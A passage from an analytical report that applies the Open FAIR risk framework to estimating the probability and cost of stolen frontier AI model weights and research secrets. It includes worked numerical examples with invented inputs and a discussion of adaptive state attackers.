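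The developer can reduce the 20 to five by building interfaces that let staff run the model without being able to copy it. The developer has no equivalent to these interfaces for research secrets, because researchers cannot improve a training method without knowing it. Dividing the method into compartments helps, but somebody still has to put the parts together, and every barrier slows the research that makes the secrets valuable. An analyst should therefore give research secrets a lower resistance strength than the weights, and should not apply a company's SL rating to them, since RAND designed the levels for weights.

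## The size of the loss

Loss magnitude, the other half of a FAIR estimate, is what one theft costs the developer. The Open Group complains that companies tend to measure only the "easy stuff", such as staff hours and replaced equipment. After a theft of weights, these costs would probably be the smallest part of the loss.

### Primary and secondary loss

A primary loss follows directly from the attacker's action, as when the developer pays investigators to find out how someone copied the weights. A secondary loss occurs when other people react, for example when a regulator imposes a fine. The Open Group treats these people as new attackers, whose target is usually the company's money.

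Secondary losses don't always happen, so the analyst estimates their probability as well as their size. Suppose the primary loss is $15 million, and there is a 30% chance of secondary losses of $400 million. The average loss is $15 million + 0.3 × $400 million = $135 million, although the developer would lose either $15 million or $415 million.

Lost competitive advantage fits badly into FAIR's division between primary and secondary losses. The Open Group usually counts it as secondary, and as primary only when the thief directly causes it. A rival that steals the weights and sells access to them would cause a primary loss, while an intelligence service that passes them to a company in its own country would lead to a secondary one. Giving lost sales their own probability matters more than choosing the category, because a rival can take customers even if nobody discovers the theft.

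### The six forms of loss

The Open Group sorts all losses into six forms. For stolen weights, they might cover the following:

| Form | What it would cover | Evidence for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Sales and staff time lost while systems are offline | Daily revenue, length of past outages |
| Response | Investigators, lawyers and public relations | Bills and staff hours from earlier incidents |
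| Replacement | New keys, and hardware the developer no longer trusts | Purchase prices |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties, damages and settlements | Legal limits, contract terms, similar cases |
| Competitive advantage | Profit lost to whoever uses the stolen model | Sales by product, rivals' computing capacity |
| Reputation | Customers and partners who leave, costlier capital | Contract renewals and borrowing costs after earlier incidents |

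Replacement and productivity losses should be small, because the developer still has its own copy of the weights and can keep selling access to the model. The main exception is a shutdown to look for intruders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion over nine months, or about $120 million a day. Taking every service offline for a day could cost up to that much, though less if customers wait for service to return.

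A government could also force a shutdown. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and the company suspended all customer access until the department lifted them. A similar order after a theft would cause a productivity loss, which The Open Group considers unusual among secondary losses.

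Response costs are the easiest to estimate. If 100 people work on the incident for 60 days at $2,000 a day each, the response costs $12 million.

Fines and judgments depend partly on whether the developer took reasonable care. The Open Group observes that thefts by malicious insiders have typically not led to large regulatory or reputational losses, because people accept that trusted insiders are very hard to guard against. Regulators and customers might be similarly forgiving if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, but probably not if the developer had left a password exposed.

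An analyst can easily count some losses twice when estimating damage to reputation. The Open Group treats a lower share price as reputation loss, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so investors would quickly put a number on a theft. That number would already include their guesses about lost sales and fines. If a theft took $20 billion off the company's market value and the analyst added $5 billion for lost profits, the $5 billion would probably be counted twice.

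O-RA models the six forms of loss as statistically independent, which is unrealistic if the thief publishes the weights. Publication could drive away the developer's customers and bring lawsuits at the same time. Suppose each would cost $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, there is a 1% chance of losing $2 billion. If they always happen together, the chance is 10%. The average loss is $200 million either way, so reporting only the average would hide the difference.

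### Training cost and lost profit

A developer whose weights are copied still has the model and does not have to pay to train it again, so the training cost, though known, is a poor measure of the loss. It would be a good measure if the thief had destroyed the only copy and the developer had to retrain the model. Anthropic's prospectus puts the cost of training a frontier model at many millions of dollars, EconoTimes reports, and *AI Security Priorities* estimated it at hundreds of millions.

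Training cost is closer to what the thief saves, which can be much more or much less than what the developer loses. An intelligence agency that uses the model to sort intercepted messages might save $500 million without the developer losing any customers. A criminal group that publishes the weights saves nothing if it never intended to train a model, but the developer could lose many customers. Training cost is also a poor guide to what a model earns. At Anthropic's 2026 rate, $500 million is about four days' revenue, although several models earn that revenue and most of it is not profit.

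The figure is more useful for estimating the probability of action. A rival that could train an equally good model for $500 million has little commercial reason to spend more than that to steal one.

A better measure of the developer's loss is how much the theft reduces its profit. This equals the lost revenue minus any costs the developer avoids by serving fewer customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%. At that margin, $1 billion in lost sales would reduce profit by only $110 million.

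But this calculation assumes that costs fall in proportion to sales, and Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. If the company pays for chips that stand idle, it loses nearly the whole $1 billion. If it is turning customers away for lack of computing power, it can use the same chips to serve somebody else and may lose very little. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has committed to buy, which makes a small loss more plausible for now. The analyst therefore needs to know how much of the developer's computing power will be in use, as well as how many customers might leave.

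### What the thief can do with the model

The Open Group calls an attacker's ability to exploit an asset after the breach "threat competence." This differs from threat capability, which affects whether the theft succeeds. A thief can be excellent at breaking in without knowing how to run a business.

A thief who wants to take the developer's customers has to be able to do the following:

- Run the model at scale. A copy on one rack of servers can serve an intelligence agency's analysts but not millions of customers.
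- Sell it where the developer sells. A company that offers the stolen model only in a country the developer doesn't serve takes none of its current sales. Even in a shared market, customers may be hard to move. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of business spending on AI coding tools and argues that it is embedded too deeply in customers' software and compliance systems for a change of model to dislodge it.
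- Keep improving it. The developer will release a better model, and a thief who cannot do the same is left selling an old one.

A state intelligence service may have very high capability and almost no commercial competence, but it could give the weights to companies that have that competence. A criminal group probably cannot do any of the three, but if it published the weights, everyone would have access to them, including firms with data centres and salespeople. The Open Group defines competence as a property of the attacker, but for stolen weights the analyst should consider the competence of everyone likely to obtain them.

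### What Anthropic told investors

In the registration statement it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic calls model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to Zhou's summary. It also warns that outsiders who copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models could make its products less distinctive, help competitors launch cheaper ones and reproduce its models' abilities without its safety controls.

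These warnings support the view that competitive advantage would be the main commercial loss, but they are weak evidence of how large that loss would be. Companies selling shares must disclose what might go wrong and have good reason to be thorough. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing.

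Anthropic's spending is better evidence of the size of the loss than its warnings are. EconoTimes reports that the company delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. An analyst who knew what the delay cost and how much it lowered the chance of theft could work out how large a loss would justify it. If, to use invented figures, the delay cost $300 million and lowered the chance from 10% to 7%, it was worthwhile only if a theft would cost at least $300 million / 0.03 = $10 billion. An analyst at Anthropic could replace these figures with internal estimates.

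The result would not measure commercial loss alone, because Anthropic may have accepted the delay partly to protect other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

### How quickly the value of stolen weights falls

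Stolen weights lose value as equally good models become cheaper to train. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, if a model cost $500 million to train, a competent rival could train its equal for $125 million after one year, $31 million after two and $8 million after three. This is roughly consistent with the estimate from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the computing power needed halves every eight months, which by itself makes training 2.8 times cheaper each year. To account for the rest, a dollar would have to buy about 40% more computing power each year.

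The fall in training cost limits what a rival gains from an old model. After two years, a rival that knows how to train models saves at most $31 million by stealing this one. The falling cost also limits the developer's loss, because by then customers may be able to buy an equally good model from several honest companies. A thief without the knowledge or chips to train a model saves more than $31 million but is also less likely to be a serious competitor.

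The developer's loss of sales may follow a different timetable. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of models' abilities, has a half-life of six to 12 months. Suppose a thief initially takes sales that would have earned the developer profit at a rate of $200 million a year, and this rate falls in line with the lead. The total loss is 200 × *h*/ln 2, where *h* is the half-life in years:

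| Half-life of the lead | Thief starts selling at once | Thief needs a year to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $144 million | $36 million |
| 12 months | $289 million | $144 million |

If the thief takes a year longer to use the weights, the loss falls by half or by three-quarters, so delay can protect the developer almost as well as the thief's lack of chips.

PitchBook's half-life is an investment analyst's judgement, with the qualification that the cost to customers of switching suppliers does not fall in the same way. That cost helps the developer keep its customers, but if the thief wins a customer early, the same cost makes it hard for the developer to win that customer back, even after the stolen model is out of date. The totals in the table would then be too low.

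### Research secrets may last longer

A better training method can be useful for several generations of models, so it can keep its value after the first model it helped to build has lost much of its own. The method loses value when rivals discover it themselves, somebody publishes it or a better one replaces it. A developer could estimate how long this takes by listing methods it once kept secret and noting when each appeared elsewhere.

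The difference affects which year's profits belong in the estimate. Dujmovic's *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. If someone steals the company's weights at the end of 2026, only 6% to 25% of the model's lead would remain two years later at PitchBook's half-lives, so most of the 2028 revenue would be irrelevant to the loss. A training method might still give the company an advantage then, and if its theft reduced 2028 sales by 1%, the company would lose about $2 billion in revenue that year. The company's projection may prove far too high, but an estimate for a long-lived secret has to include some forecast of this kind.

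Many secrets will be worth much less, because a rival may be a month from finding the same method or may lack the chips to use it. The range for research secrets should therefore start lower and end higher than the range for weights.

If a thief steals both the weights and the methods, the developer can lose more than the sum of the two separate estimates. The weights give the thief a product, and the methods help the thief keep it up to date. The ability to keep it up to date is the part of threat competence that a thief is most likely to lack.

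### Harm to people outside the company

All the losses described so far fall on the developer, and Open FAIR counts no others. Suppose a criminal group removes the safeguards from a stolen model and uses it to attack hospitals, causing $5 billion of damage. If the victims sue the developer and settle for $50 million, the FAIR analysis records $50 million plus legal fees. If nobody can prove which model the criminals used, the analysis may record no loss from the attacks.

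A shift in military power is even less visible. If a state uses stolen weights to find weaknesses in another country's weapons, there may be no lawsuit or fine, and the developer might lose no money.

The developer's loss is also capped, unlike the public's. The Open Group says secondary losses can build on one another until a company fails, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did in 2002. The owners of a failed company can lose no more than their investment. Dujmovic reported that investors were considering valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion before its shares went on sale, so the cap could be very high. The company's analysis would still leave out any harm beyond it.

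Anthropic's filing describes both kinds of loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Ortutay quotes a passage about models developing faster than safety measures that lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to the business. A filing for investors concentrates on what investors could lose, just as a FAIR analysis for the developer concentrates on what the developer could lose.

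This can lead a company to reject security measures that would be good value for society. Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the public $20 billion, the measure saves the developer an average of $40 million a year, much less than it costs, but prevents an average of $400 million a year in public harm. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

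### Making the public the stakeholder

FAIR's defenders can reply that the analyst chose the wrong stakeholder. The stakeholder doesn't have to be a company for the arithmetic to work, so a government could commission a second analysis that counts losses to its own citizens. The Open Group gives military secrets and secret alliances as non-commercial examples of competitive advantage.

This is a good reply, although it stretches the definitions. The primary stakeholder is supposed to own the asset or be accountable for it. A government does not own a private company's weights, but it could reasonably claim to be accountable for the consequences of their theft. Anthropic's board also has reason to request such an analysis, since the law requires it to consider people outside the company.

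Some of the developer's losses are gains to others, so the public analysis has to count those gains as well as the extra harm. A fine is income for the government, and a customer who switches to a cheaper service based on the stolen weights saves money. The analyst also has to decide which countries to count, because a transfer of military advantage is a loss to one country and a gain to another.

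The Open Group requires analysts to express all losses in economic terms, which is harder for the public's losses. Governments put a monetary value on reducing the risk of death when they assess safety rules, so an analyst can do the same for deaths caused by misuse. Military advantage has no comparable price. An analyst could count what the country would have to spend to restore its earlier position, but only if money can restore it. Otherwise, it seems more honest to report deaths, months of lost technological lead and dollars separately, although this departs from Open FAIR and leaves the decision-maker to weigh them.

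### When the average stops being useful

A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, so its average can be far above its median. If its 90% range runs from $1 million to $10 billion, the median is $100 million but the average is about $5 billion, largely because of a few very large losses.

Public harm from a stolen model could have an even heavier tail. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the harm exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the smallest possible harm, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The average is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With an illustrative minimum of $100 million:

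| α | Chance that harm exceeds $10 billion | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | $200 million |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | $300 million |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | $1.1 billion |
| 1 | 1% | No finite average |

The last two rows give similar chances of exceeding $10 billion, but one has an average of $1.1 billion and the other has no finite average. Telling them apart would require records of many disasters. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on frequency and severity are limited even for scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content, which are well documented. For disasters caused by stolen frontier weights, there are no data. An analyst running a Monte Carlo simulation would miss the problem unless they looked for it, because any finite number of draws has an average. With α at 1 or below, that average tends to keep rising as the number of draws increases.

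Real harm cannot be infinite, because the number of people and the amount of wealth are limited. Setting a maximum loss makes the average finite, but the average may then depend mainly on the maximum. If α is 0.5 and the minimum is $100 million, a maximum of $1 trillion gives an average of $10 billion, and a maximum of $100 trillion gives $100 billion. Human extinction has no agreed dollar value, so an analyst who includes it could make the average almost anything. A log-normal distribution also has a finite average, but it assumes a thinner tail, and nobody has the evidence to justify that assumption.

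The probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, by contrast, exists even when the average loss does not. A government could ask for the yearly probability that stolen weights contribute to more than 1,000 deaths, then decide how low that probability has to be. A single threshold treats 1,001 deaths and a billion deaths alike, so the government would need several. The probabilities for the highest thresholds would still depend almost entirely on judgement, but an error in one would not change all the others.

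## A worked estimate for one developer and one year

The estimate below covers the weights of an imaginary developer's newest model over the next 12 months. Every input is invented to show the method. A loss event occurs when a usable copy of the weights reaches a place the developer neither controls nor has approved. An attempt is one group's sustained campaign to steal the weights.

| Threat community | Attempts a year | Vulnerability | Thefts a year |
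|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| An employee acting alone | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A state service | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Total | 5.15 | | 0.28 |

In a real analysis, The Open Group would require the analyst to record the source and reasoning behind each of these figures.

### Combining the three threat communities

The chance of at least one theft in the year is 1 − e^(−0.28), or about 24%. Adding the separate probabilities for the three communities (3.9%, 4.9% and 17.3%) gives 26%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which two of them commit thefts.

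Criminal groups make 78% of the attempts but commit only 14% of the thefts, while the state makes 18% of the attempts and commits 68% of the thefts. A security team that judged the danger by the number of attacks it sees would therefore worry about the wrong group. Multiplying the average of the three vulnerabilities, about 0.15, by the 5.15 attempts gives 0.79 thefts a year, almost three times the correct total. The analyst therefore has to calculate each community's frequency separately before adding them.

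The formula uses the same assumptions as before, which together describe a Poisson process. According to *Loss modelling from first principles*, a paper by a working party of actuaries, the Poisson distribution is a traditional choice for counting losses because it is familiar and easy to work with. Those are good reasons to start with it, but they are not evidence that weight thefts follow it.

The 24% also looks more precise than it is, because several of the inputs have only one significant digit. "Roughly one in four" is a fair summary for a board. The extra digits below are only so readers can check the arithmetic.

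### Replacing the state's figures with ranges

The state contributes most of the thefts, and its figures are also the hardest to estimate. Suppose the analyst puts the state's attempts per year between 0.3 and 3 and vulnerability between 0.05 and 0.8, with 90% confidence in each range. Both inputs have a log-normal distribution, so the median of each is the square root of the product of its endpoints. The medians are √(0.3 × 3) ≈ 0.95 attempts and √(0.05 × 0.8) = 0.2 for vulnerability, as in the first table.

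Multiplying the two low ends and then the two high ends would give 0.015 to 2.4 thefts a year, which is too wide for the same reason as the 10 to 90 plays in the Shakespeare example. A Monte Carlo simulation would find the right range, but for two independent log-normal inputs, the analyst can also calculate it directly:

1. Divide the top of each range by the bottom. The ratios are 10 for attempts and 16 for vulnerability.
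2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio, square both and add them: 5.30 + 7.69 = 12.99.
3. Take half the square root of the sum, which is 1.80.
4. Divide and multiply the median frequency, 0.19, by e^1.80, or about 6.06.

The frequency then runs from 0.03 to 1.15 thefts a year:

| State service | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
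| Thefts a year | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| Chance of at least one theft | 3% | 17% | 68% |

The range from 3% to 68% describes how unsure the analyst is. If a director asks for a single probability, the right answer is the average over all the draws, which is about 24%, not the median of 17%. To see why, suppose an analyst thought the chance was equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Over many such cases, thefts would happen 30% of the time. (The 24% here is for the state alone. It matches the earlier figure for all three communities only by coincidence.)

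### Capping vulnerability at 1

A log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so about 3% of the draws give a vulnerability above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The Open Group likewise says that an asset cannot be more than 100% vulnerable to a particular attacker using a particular route. The analyst therefore has to replace every draw above 1 with 1.

The cap has little effect here, lowering the top of the frequency range from 1.15 to about 1.10 and the top of the probability range from 68% to 67%. But more than half of the draws above 0.8 are also above 1, so the log-normal fits the upper end of this input poorly. If the analyst had chosen a range of 0.2 to 0.95, about 4% of the draws would have needed the cap, and a distribution that stays between 0 and 1 would have been a better choice.

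### Which input matters most

The logarithm of the frequency is the sum of the logarithms of attempts and vulnerability. If the two inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, and each variance is proportional to one of the squared numbers in step 2. Vulnerability therefore accounts for 7.69/12.99, or 59%, of the variance, and attempts account for the other 41%.

This gives the analyst a reason to investigate vulnerability first. If a series of security tests narrowed the vulnerability range from 0.05–0.8 to 0.1–0.4, the frequency would run from about 0.05 to 0.73 thefts a year, and the yearly probability of theft from 5% to 52%. Even such unusually informative tests would leave a very wide range, because they don't measure how often the state attacks.

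The percentages depend on how unsure this analyst is about each input. A colleague who knew the defences well but had no idea how many campaigns the state runs would find that the number of attempts mattered most.

### Adding the size of the loss

Now suppose the analyst is 90% sure that one theft by the state would cost the developer between $1 billion and $30 billion, and again uses a log-normal distribution. The median loss is √(1 × 30), or about $5.5 billion. Multiplying it by the median frequency of 0.19 gives a yearly loss of $1.0 billion. Multiplying the mean loss by the mean frequency instead gives $3.2 billion.

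The means are higher because both distributions have long upper tails. If a loss is equally likely to be half the median or twice the median, its average is 1.25 times the median, because the high value is further from the median than the low value. In this estimate, the mean frequency is 0.35 thefts a year, 1.82 times the median, and the mean loss from one theft is $9.3 billion, 1.71 times the median. The two ratios multiply to 3.1, which accounts for the whole gap.

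The mean is more useful for a budget because it includes the rare, very expensive thefts that the median product mostly leaves out. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, which the analyst knows least about. Only 5% of thefts cost more than $30 billion, but they account for 27% of the mean loss. Raising the top of the range from $30 billion to $60 billion would increase the median only from $5.5 billion to $7.7 billion, but it would increase the mean from $9.3 billion to $16.8 billion.

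The size of the loss is also the largest source of uncertainty in the yearly figure, accounting for 47% of the variance of its logarithm, compared with 31% for vulnerability and 22% for attempts. An analyst should therefore start with the cost of a theft to improve the estimate of the yearly loss, and study the defences to improve the estimate of the probability of theft.

### Correcting for a loss that can happen only once

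The $3.2 billion figure is too high because it counts the full loss for every theft. In a draw with a rate of two thefts a year, it includes 2 × $9.3 billion, or almost $19 billion. But only the first theft by each threat community counts, so the developer can lose at most $9.3 billion to this state. At that rate, there is an 86% chance of at least one theft in the year, so the draw should contribute about $8 billion.

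To make the correction, the analyst converts each draw's frequency *r* into a probability, 1 − e^(−*r*), before multiplying it by the loss. This hardly changes the draws with low frequencies but greatly reduces the contribution of the highest ones, which had supplied much of the mean:

| Calculation for the state service | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Median frequency × median loss | $1.0 billion |
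| Mean frequency × mean loss | $3.2 billion |
| The same, with vulnerability capped at 1 | $3.1 billion |
| The same, with at most one theft a year | $2.2 billion |

Other researchers build the same limit into their models. *MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Douglas Hubbard in which each threat happens either once or not at all in a simulated year. One version of the paper's own model estimates the probability of exactly one successful incident, on the grounds that an organisation will change its defences afterwards and need a new assessment. This is a second reason not to multiply the loss by two or three, since the vulnerability estimate is out of date once the developer discovers a theft.

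### Checking the procedure against published tools

pyfair, an open-source program for FAIR calculations, provides a useful check because its documentation works through an example by hand. In the first of three simulated years, attackers make 53,091 attempts to get in through open network ports, and 66% succeed. That makes 35,040 losses, which at $198 each cost about $6.9 million. The average over the three years is about $4.5 million. The weight-theft estimate follows the same order, multiplying attempts by vulnerability and then by loss.

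pyfair also requires vulnerability to lie between 0 and 1, and it allows fractional frequencies, such as 0.01 for an event that happens once a century. Another example in its documentation models a nation state, hacktivists and identity thieves separately, then adds up their losses.

The calculations differ in how they treat rare events. pyfair multiplies each simulated frequency by a simulated loss, so a typical draw for the state would be 0.19 thefts at $5.5 billion each, or a loss of $1.0 billion. An actual year can only have a whole number of thefts. Multiplying gives a correct average if repeat thefts cost as much as first ones, but the individual draws do not represent possible years. About 51% of them would show a loss above $1 billion, although the chance of such a year under these inputs is only about 22%.

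A yes-or-no draw avoids this problem. In *A cyber risk economics model for organization-wide risk management (CYREM-ORM)*, Xin, He and colleagues use such a draw for loss event frequency in a FAIR simulation and report the 50th and 90th percentiles of yearly loss. When they reconstructed the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, their results fell within the range of reported losses. This supports using the technique, but Equifax is a far easier case than weight theft because its losses are on record.

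Using the log-normal also departs from common practice. FAIR analysts more often use a PERT distribution, for which they specify a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, although the FAIR Institute says FAIR does not require PERT. For a loss with a minimum of $1 billion, a most likely value of $5.5 billion and a maximum of $30 billion, the PERT mean is (1 + 4 × 5.5 + 30)/6 = $8.8 billion, close to the log-normal's $9.3 billion. But a loss above $30 billion is impossible under PERT and has a 5% chance under the log-normal.

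### What a board could do with the result

About 76% of simulated years contain no theft by the state, so the median yearly loss is zero. The average is $2.2 billion, but a loss near that amount is unlikely, because a year without a theft costs nothing and a year with one usually costs much more. A board also needs to know how large the loss could be in a bad year.

The documentation for aggregate, a software package for actuaries, gives a shortcut for finding the yearly loss that the developer has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst divides 5% by the 23.6% average chance of a theft, which gives 21%, and then finds the loss that 21% of thefts would exceed, about $12.5 billion. The board can compare that figure with what The Open Group calls the company's capacity for loss, the amount it could lose and remain solvent. The board's tolerance for loss may be much lower, since directors can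 refuse a risk that the company could survive.

FAIR is probably most useful for comparing controls. Boise State's *Module 5*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives an example in which a new firewall reduces the number of incidents from 3 to 0.6, while the cost of each incident stays at $10,000. The total cost of incidents falls from $30,000 to $6,000, so a firewall that costs $15,000 saves $24,000 in losses.

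Suppose the imaginary developer is considering two measures. Strict limits on outbound data would halve the state's chance of success, from 0.2 to 0.1, at a cost of $300 million a year. Removing access from half the employees who have it would halve the expected number of employee attempts, from 0.2 to 0.1, at a cost of $20 million a year. The table uses the single figures for all three communities and assumes that any theft costs $9.3 billion on average:

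| Option | Thefts a year | Chance of a theft | Average loss avoided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0.28 | 24.4% | | |
| Limits on outbound data | 0.185 | 16.9% | $700 million | $300 million |
| Fewer employees with access | 0.255 | 22.5% | $180 million | $20 million |

Both measures are worth their price under these assumptions. The data limits prevent about four times as much loss as reducing access does, but reducing access prevents more loss per dollar. Reducing access may be worth more than the table shows, because the table includes only its effect on employees who act alone, and it would also leave a state with fewer employees to bribe.

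When directors disagree about the inputs, The Open Group suggests running the analysis with each side's figures to see whether the disagreement matters. If one director thinks the state makes 0.3 attempts a year and another thinks it makes three, the data limits prevent 0.03 or 0.3 thefts a year. Both figures are higher than the 0.025 that reducing access prevents, so the directors can agree on which measure prevents more thefts without settling the argument. A dispute about vulnerability can change which measure prevents more. If the state's chance of success is only 0.05, the data limits prevent about 0.024 thefts, slightly fewer than reducing access does. Across the full ranges for the state, reducing access prevents more thefts than the data limits do in about 11% of draws.

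The size of the loss affects whether either measure is worth buying, but not which one prevents more, because the same figure multiplies both rows. The data limits are worth buying only if a theft costs more than about $4 billion on average, while reducing access is worth buying if it costs just over $1 billion. A director who thinks the analyst's loss range is several times too high could therefore reasonably vote for reducing access, the cheaper measure, and against the data limits.

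## State attackers who adapt and persist

Multiplying attempts by vulnerability, as the worked estimate did, gives the right number of thefts only under certain conditions. The Open Group summarizes them in O-RA by assuming that the FAIR factors are "independently identically distributed", and O-RT repeats the phrase. Statisticians normally use it for repeated draws from a single distribution, such as rolls of the same die. FAIR's factors cannot share a distribution, because one is a number of attempts and another is a probability. The most sensible reading is that no factor influences another and that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts.

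That reading commits the analyst to four premises:

- The number of attempts does not depend on vulnerability. If it does, multiplying the two averages gives the wrong average number of thefts.
- Every attempt has the same chance of success, so an estimate for an ordinary attempt on an ordinary day applies to all of them.
- The result of one attempt is no evidence about the next. The average number of thefts doesn't depend on this, but the formula 1 − e^(−*r*) for the chance of at least one theft does.
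- A theft at one developer is unrelated to a theft at another. A single company's analysis can ignore this, but anyone who combines the risks of several companies cannot.

These premises are roughly true of stolen laptops, because laptop thieves rarely spend years studying one company and targeting it repeatedly, as a state intelligence service that wants one developer's weights can.

### Five campaigns against one developer

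Suppose a state service runs five campaigns against the same developer over several years, targeting the newest model each time, and vulnerability is 0.2 for each campaign. If the campaigns are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 67%.

But the 0.2 may express the analyst's doubt about whether this service can beat this defence at all. Perhaps there is a 20% chance that every campaign succeeds and an 80% chance that every campaign fails. The chance of at least one theft in five campaigns is then still 20%. The average number of thefts is 5 × 0.2 = 1 in both cases, so an analyst who only multiplies won't see the difference.

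FAIR's percentile method leads analysts to the 67%, although its own logic supports the 20%. Applying one vulnerability figure to every attempt treats each campaign as a new random draw of attacker and defence, the same mistake the analyst made in the earlier example of three intelligence services. But a service on its fifth campaign is the same attacker facing the same defence, so if it outranked the defence the first time, it still does. The analyst can correct this by drawing each rank once per simulated run and using it for every attempt in that run.

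Real campaigns involve some luck, so the answer probably lies between the two. If vulnerability is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.05, which again averages 0.2, the chance of at least one theft in five campaigns is about 56%. Four failed campaigns would lower the fifth's chance of success to about 10%, because they suggest that vulnerability is the lower value. A developer that has beaten several campaigns can be somewhat reassured, but only if it would have noticed a successful one.

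A failed campaign can teach the service which employees report a suspicious approach and how quickly the security team reacts. If each failure raises the next campaign's chance of success by five percentage points, from 20% for the first to 40% for the fifth, the chance of at least one theft rises to 84%. If the developer instead learns from each failure and closes a route, so that the chance of success falls by five points each time, the chance of at least one theft is only 42%. The service has the advantage because it learns from all its own attempts, while the developer learns only from those it detects.

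### When defences affect the number of attempts

O-RA itself conflicts with the first premise. The probability of action depends partly on the effort an attacker expects, which The Open Group explains as "how vulnerable the asset appears to be". The Open Group also lists hardening an asset as a deterrent, because many attackers are opportunists who prefer easier targets. Attempts should therefore become more frequent as vulnerability rises.

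The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate for a developer whose defences are equally likely to be weak or strong, with invented figures:

| Defences | Attempts a year | Vulnerability | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.425 |

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average vulnerability gives 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125 thefts a year, which is about a quarter too low because attempts tend to cluster where they are most likely to work.

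The product can also be too high. If the service makes 0.5 attempts a year against weak defences and two against strong ones, both rows give 0.20 thefts a year. The true average is then 0.20, but the product is still 0.3125, about 56% higher. Persistence could produce this pattern, because a service that gets the weights at the first attempt can stop, while one that keeps failing may keep trying. An analyst who doesn't know whether the service makes more attempts against weak defences or strong ones therefore can't tell whether the product is too high or too low.

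The same uncertainty affects the value of a control. In the worked estimate, limits on outbound data halved the vulnerability figure for the state attacker, which cut expected thefts from 0.19 to 0.095 a year. Expected thefts would fall further, to about 0.05, if the limits also discouraged the service enough to halve its attempts, but would stay at 0.19 if the service responded by trying twice as often.

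An intelligence service that needs one particular model can't get it from an easier target, but one that would accept any frontier model can choose among developers. Suppose two developers each have a vulnerability of 0.3, and a service makes one attempt a year against one of them, chosen at random. Each developer then has a 15% chance of a theft each year. If the first lowers its vulnerability to 0.2 and the service still chooses at random, the first developer's risk falls to 10%. But if the service notices and always attacks the second developer, the first developer's risk falls to zero and the second's rises to 30%.

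The fixed calculation understated the first developer's gain. It also overstated the public's gain, because the service's chance of getting a frontier model stayed at 30%. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes both errors in work on terrorism. Analysts tend to overrate defences when they ignore an attacker's ability to switch targets, and to underrate them when they ignore deterrence.

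### Waiting for the right day

An attacker can also choose when to act. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least some threshold *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* high and waits longer, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

Suppose a developer's vulnerability varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 0.4 equally likely. A state attacker that strikes on a random day succeeds 20% of the time. One that waits for a value of at least 0.36, which occurs on one day in ten, succeeds 38% of the time. Waiting nearly doubles vulnerability even though neither side has become stronger. A day of high vulnerability might come just after a supplier announces a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, or while the developer is moving weights between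 data centres.

A test on a date the developer picks in advance would measure something close to the 20%. This is a reason to treat ordinary test results as a lower limit on a state's chance of success, even if the testers are as skilled as the state's attackers.

If a model's lead halves every six to 12 months, as PitchBook estimates, the weights will be much less valuable to an intelligence service that waits a year for the perfect opportunity to steal them. The service can wait longer to steal research secrets that stay useful for several generations of models.

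### What the attacker knows and the analyst does not

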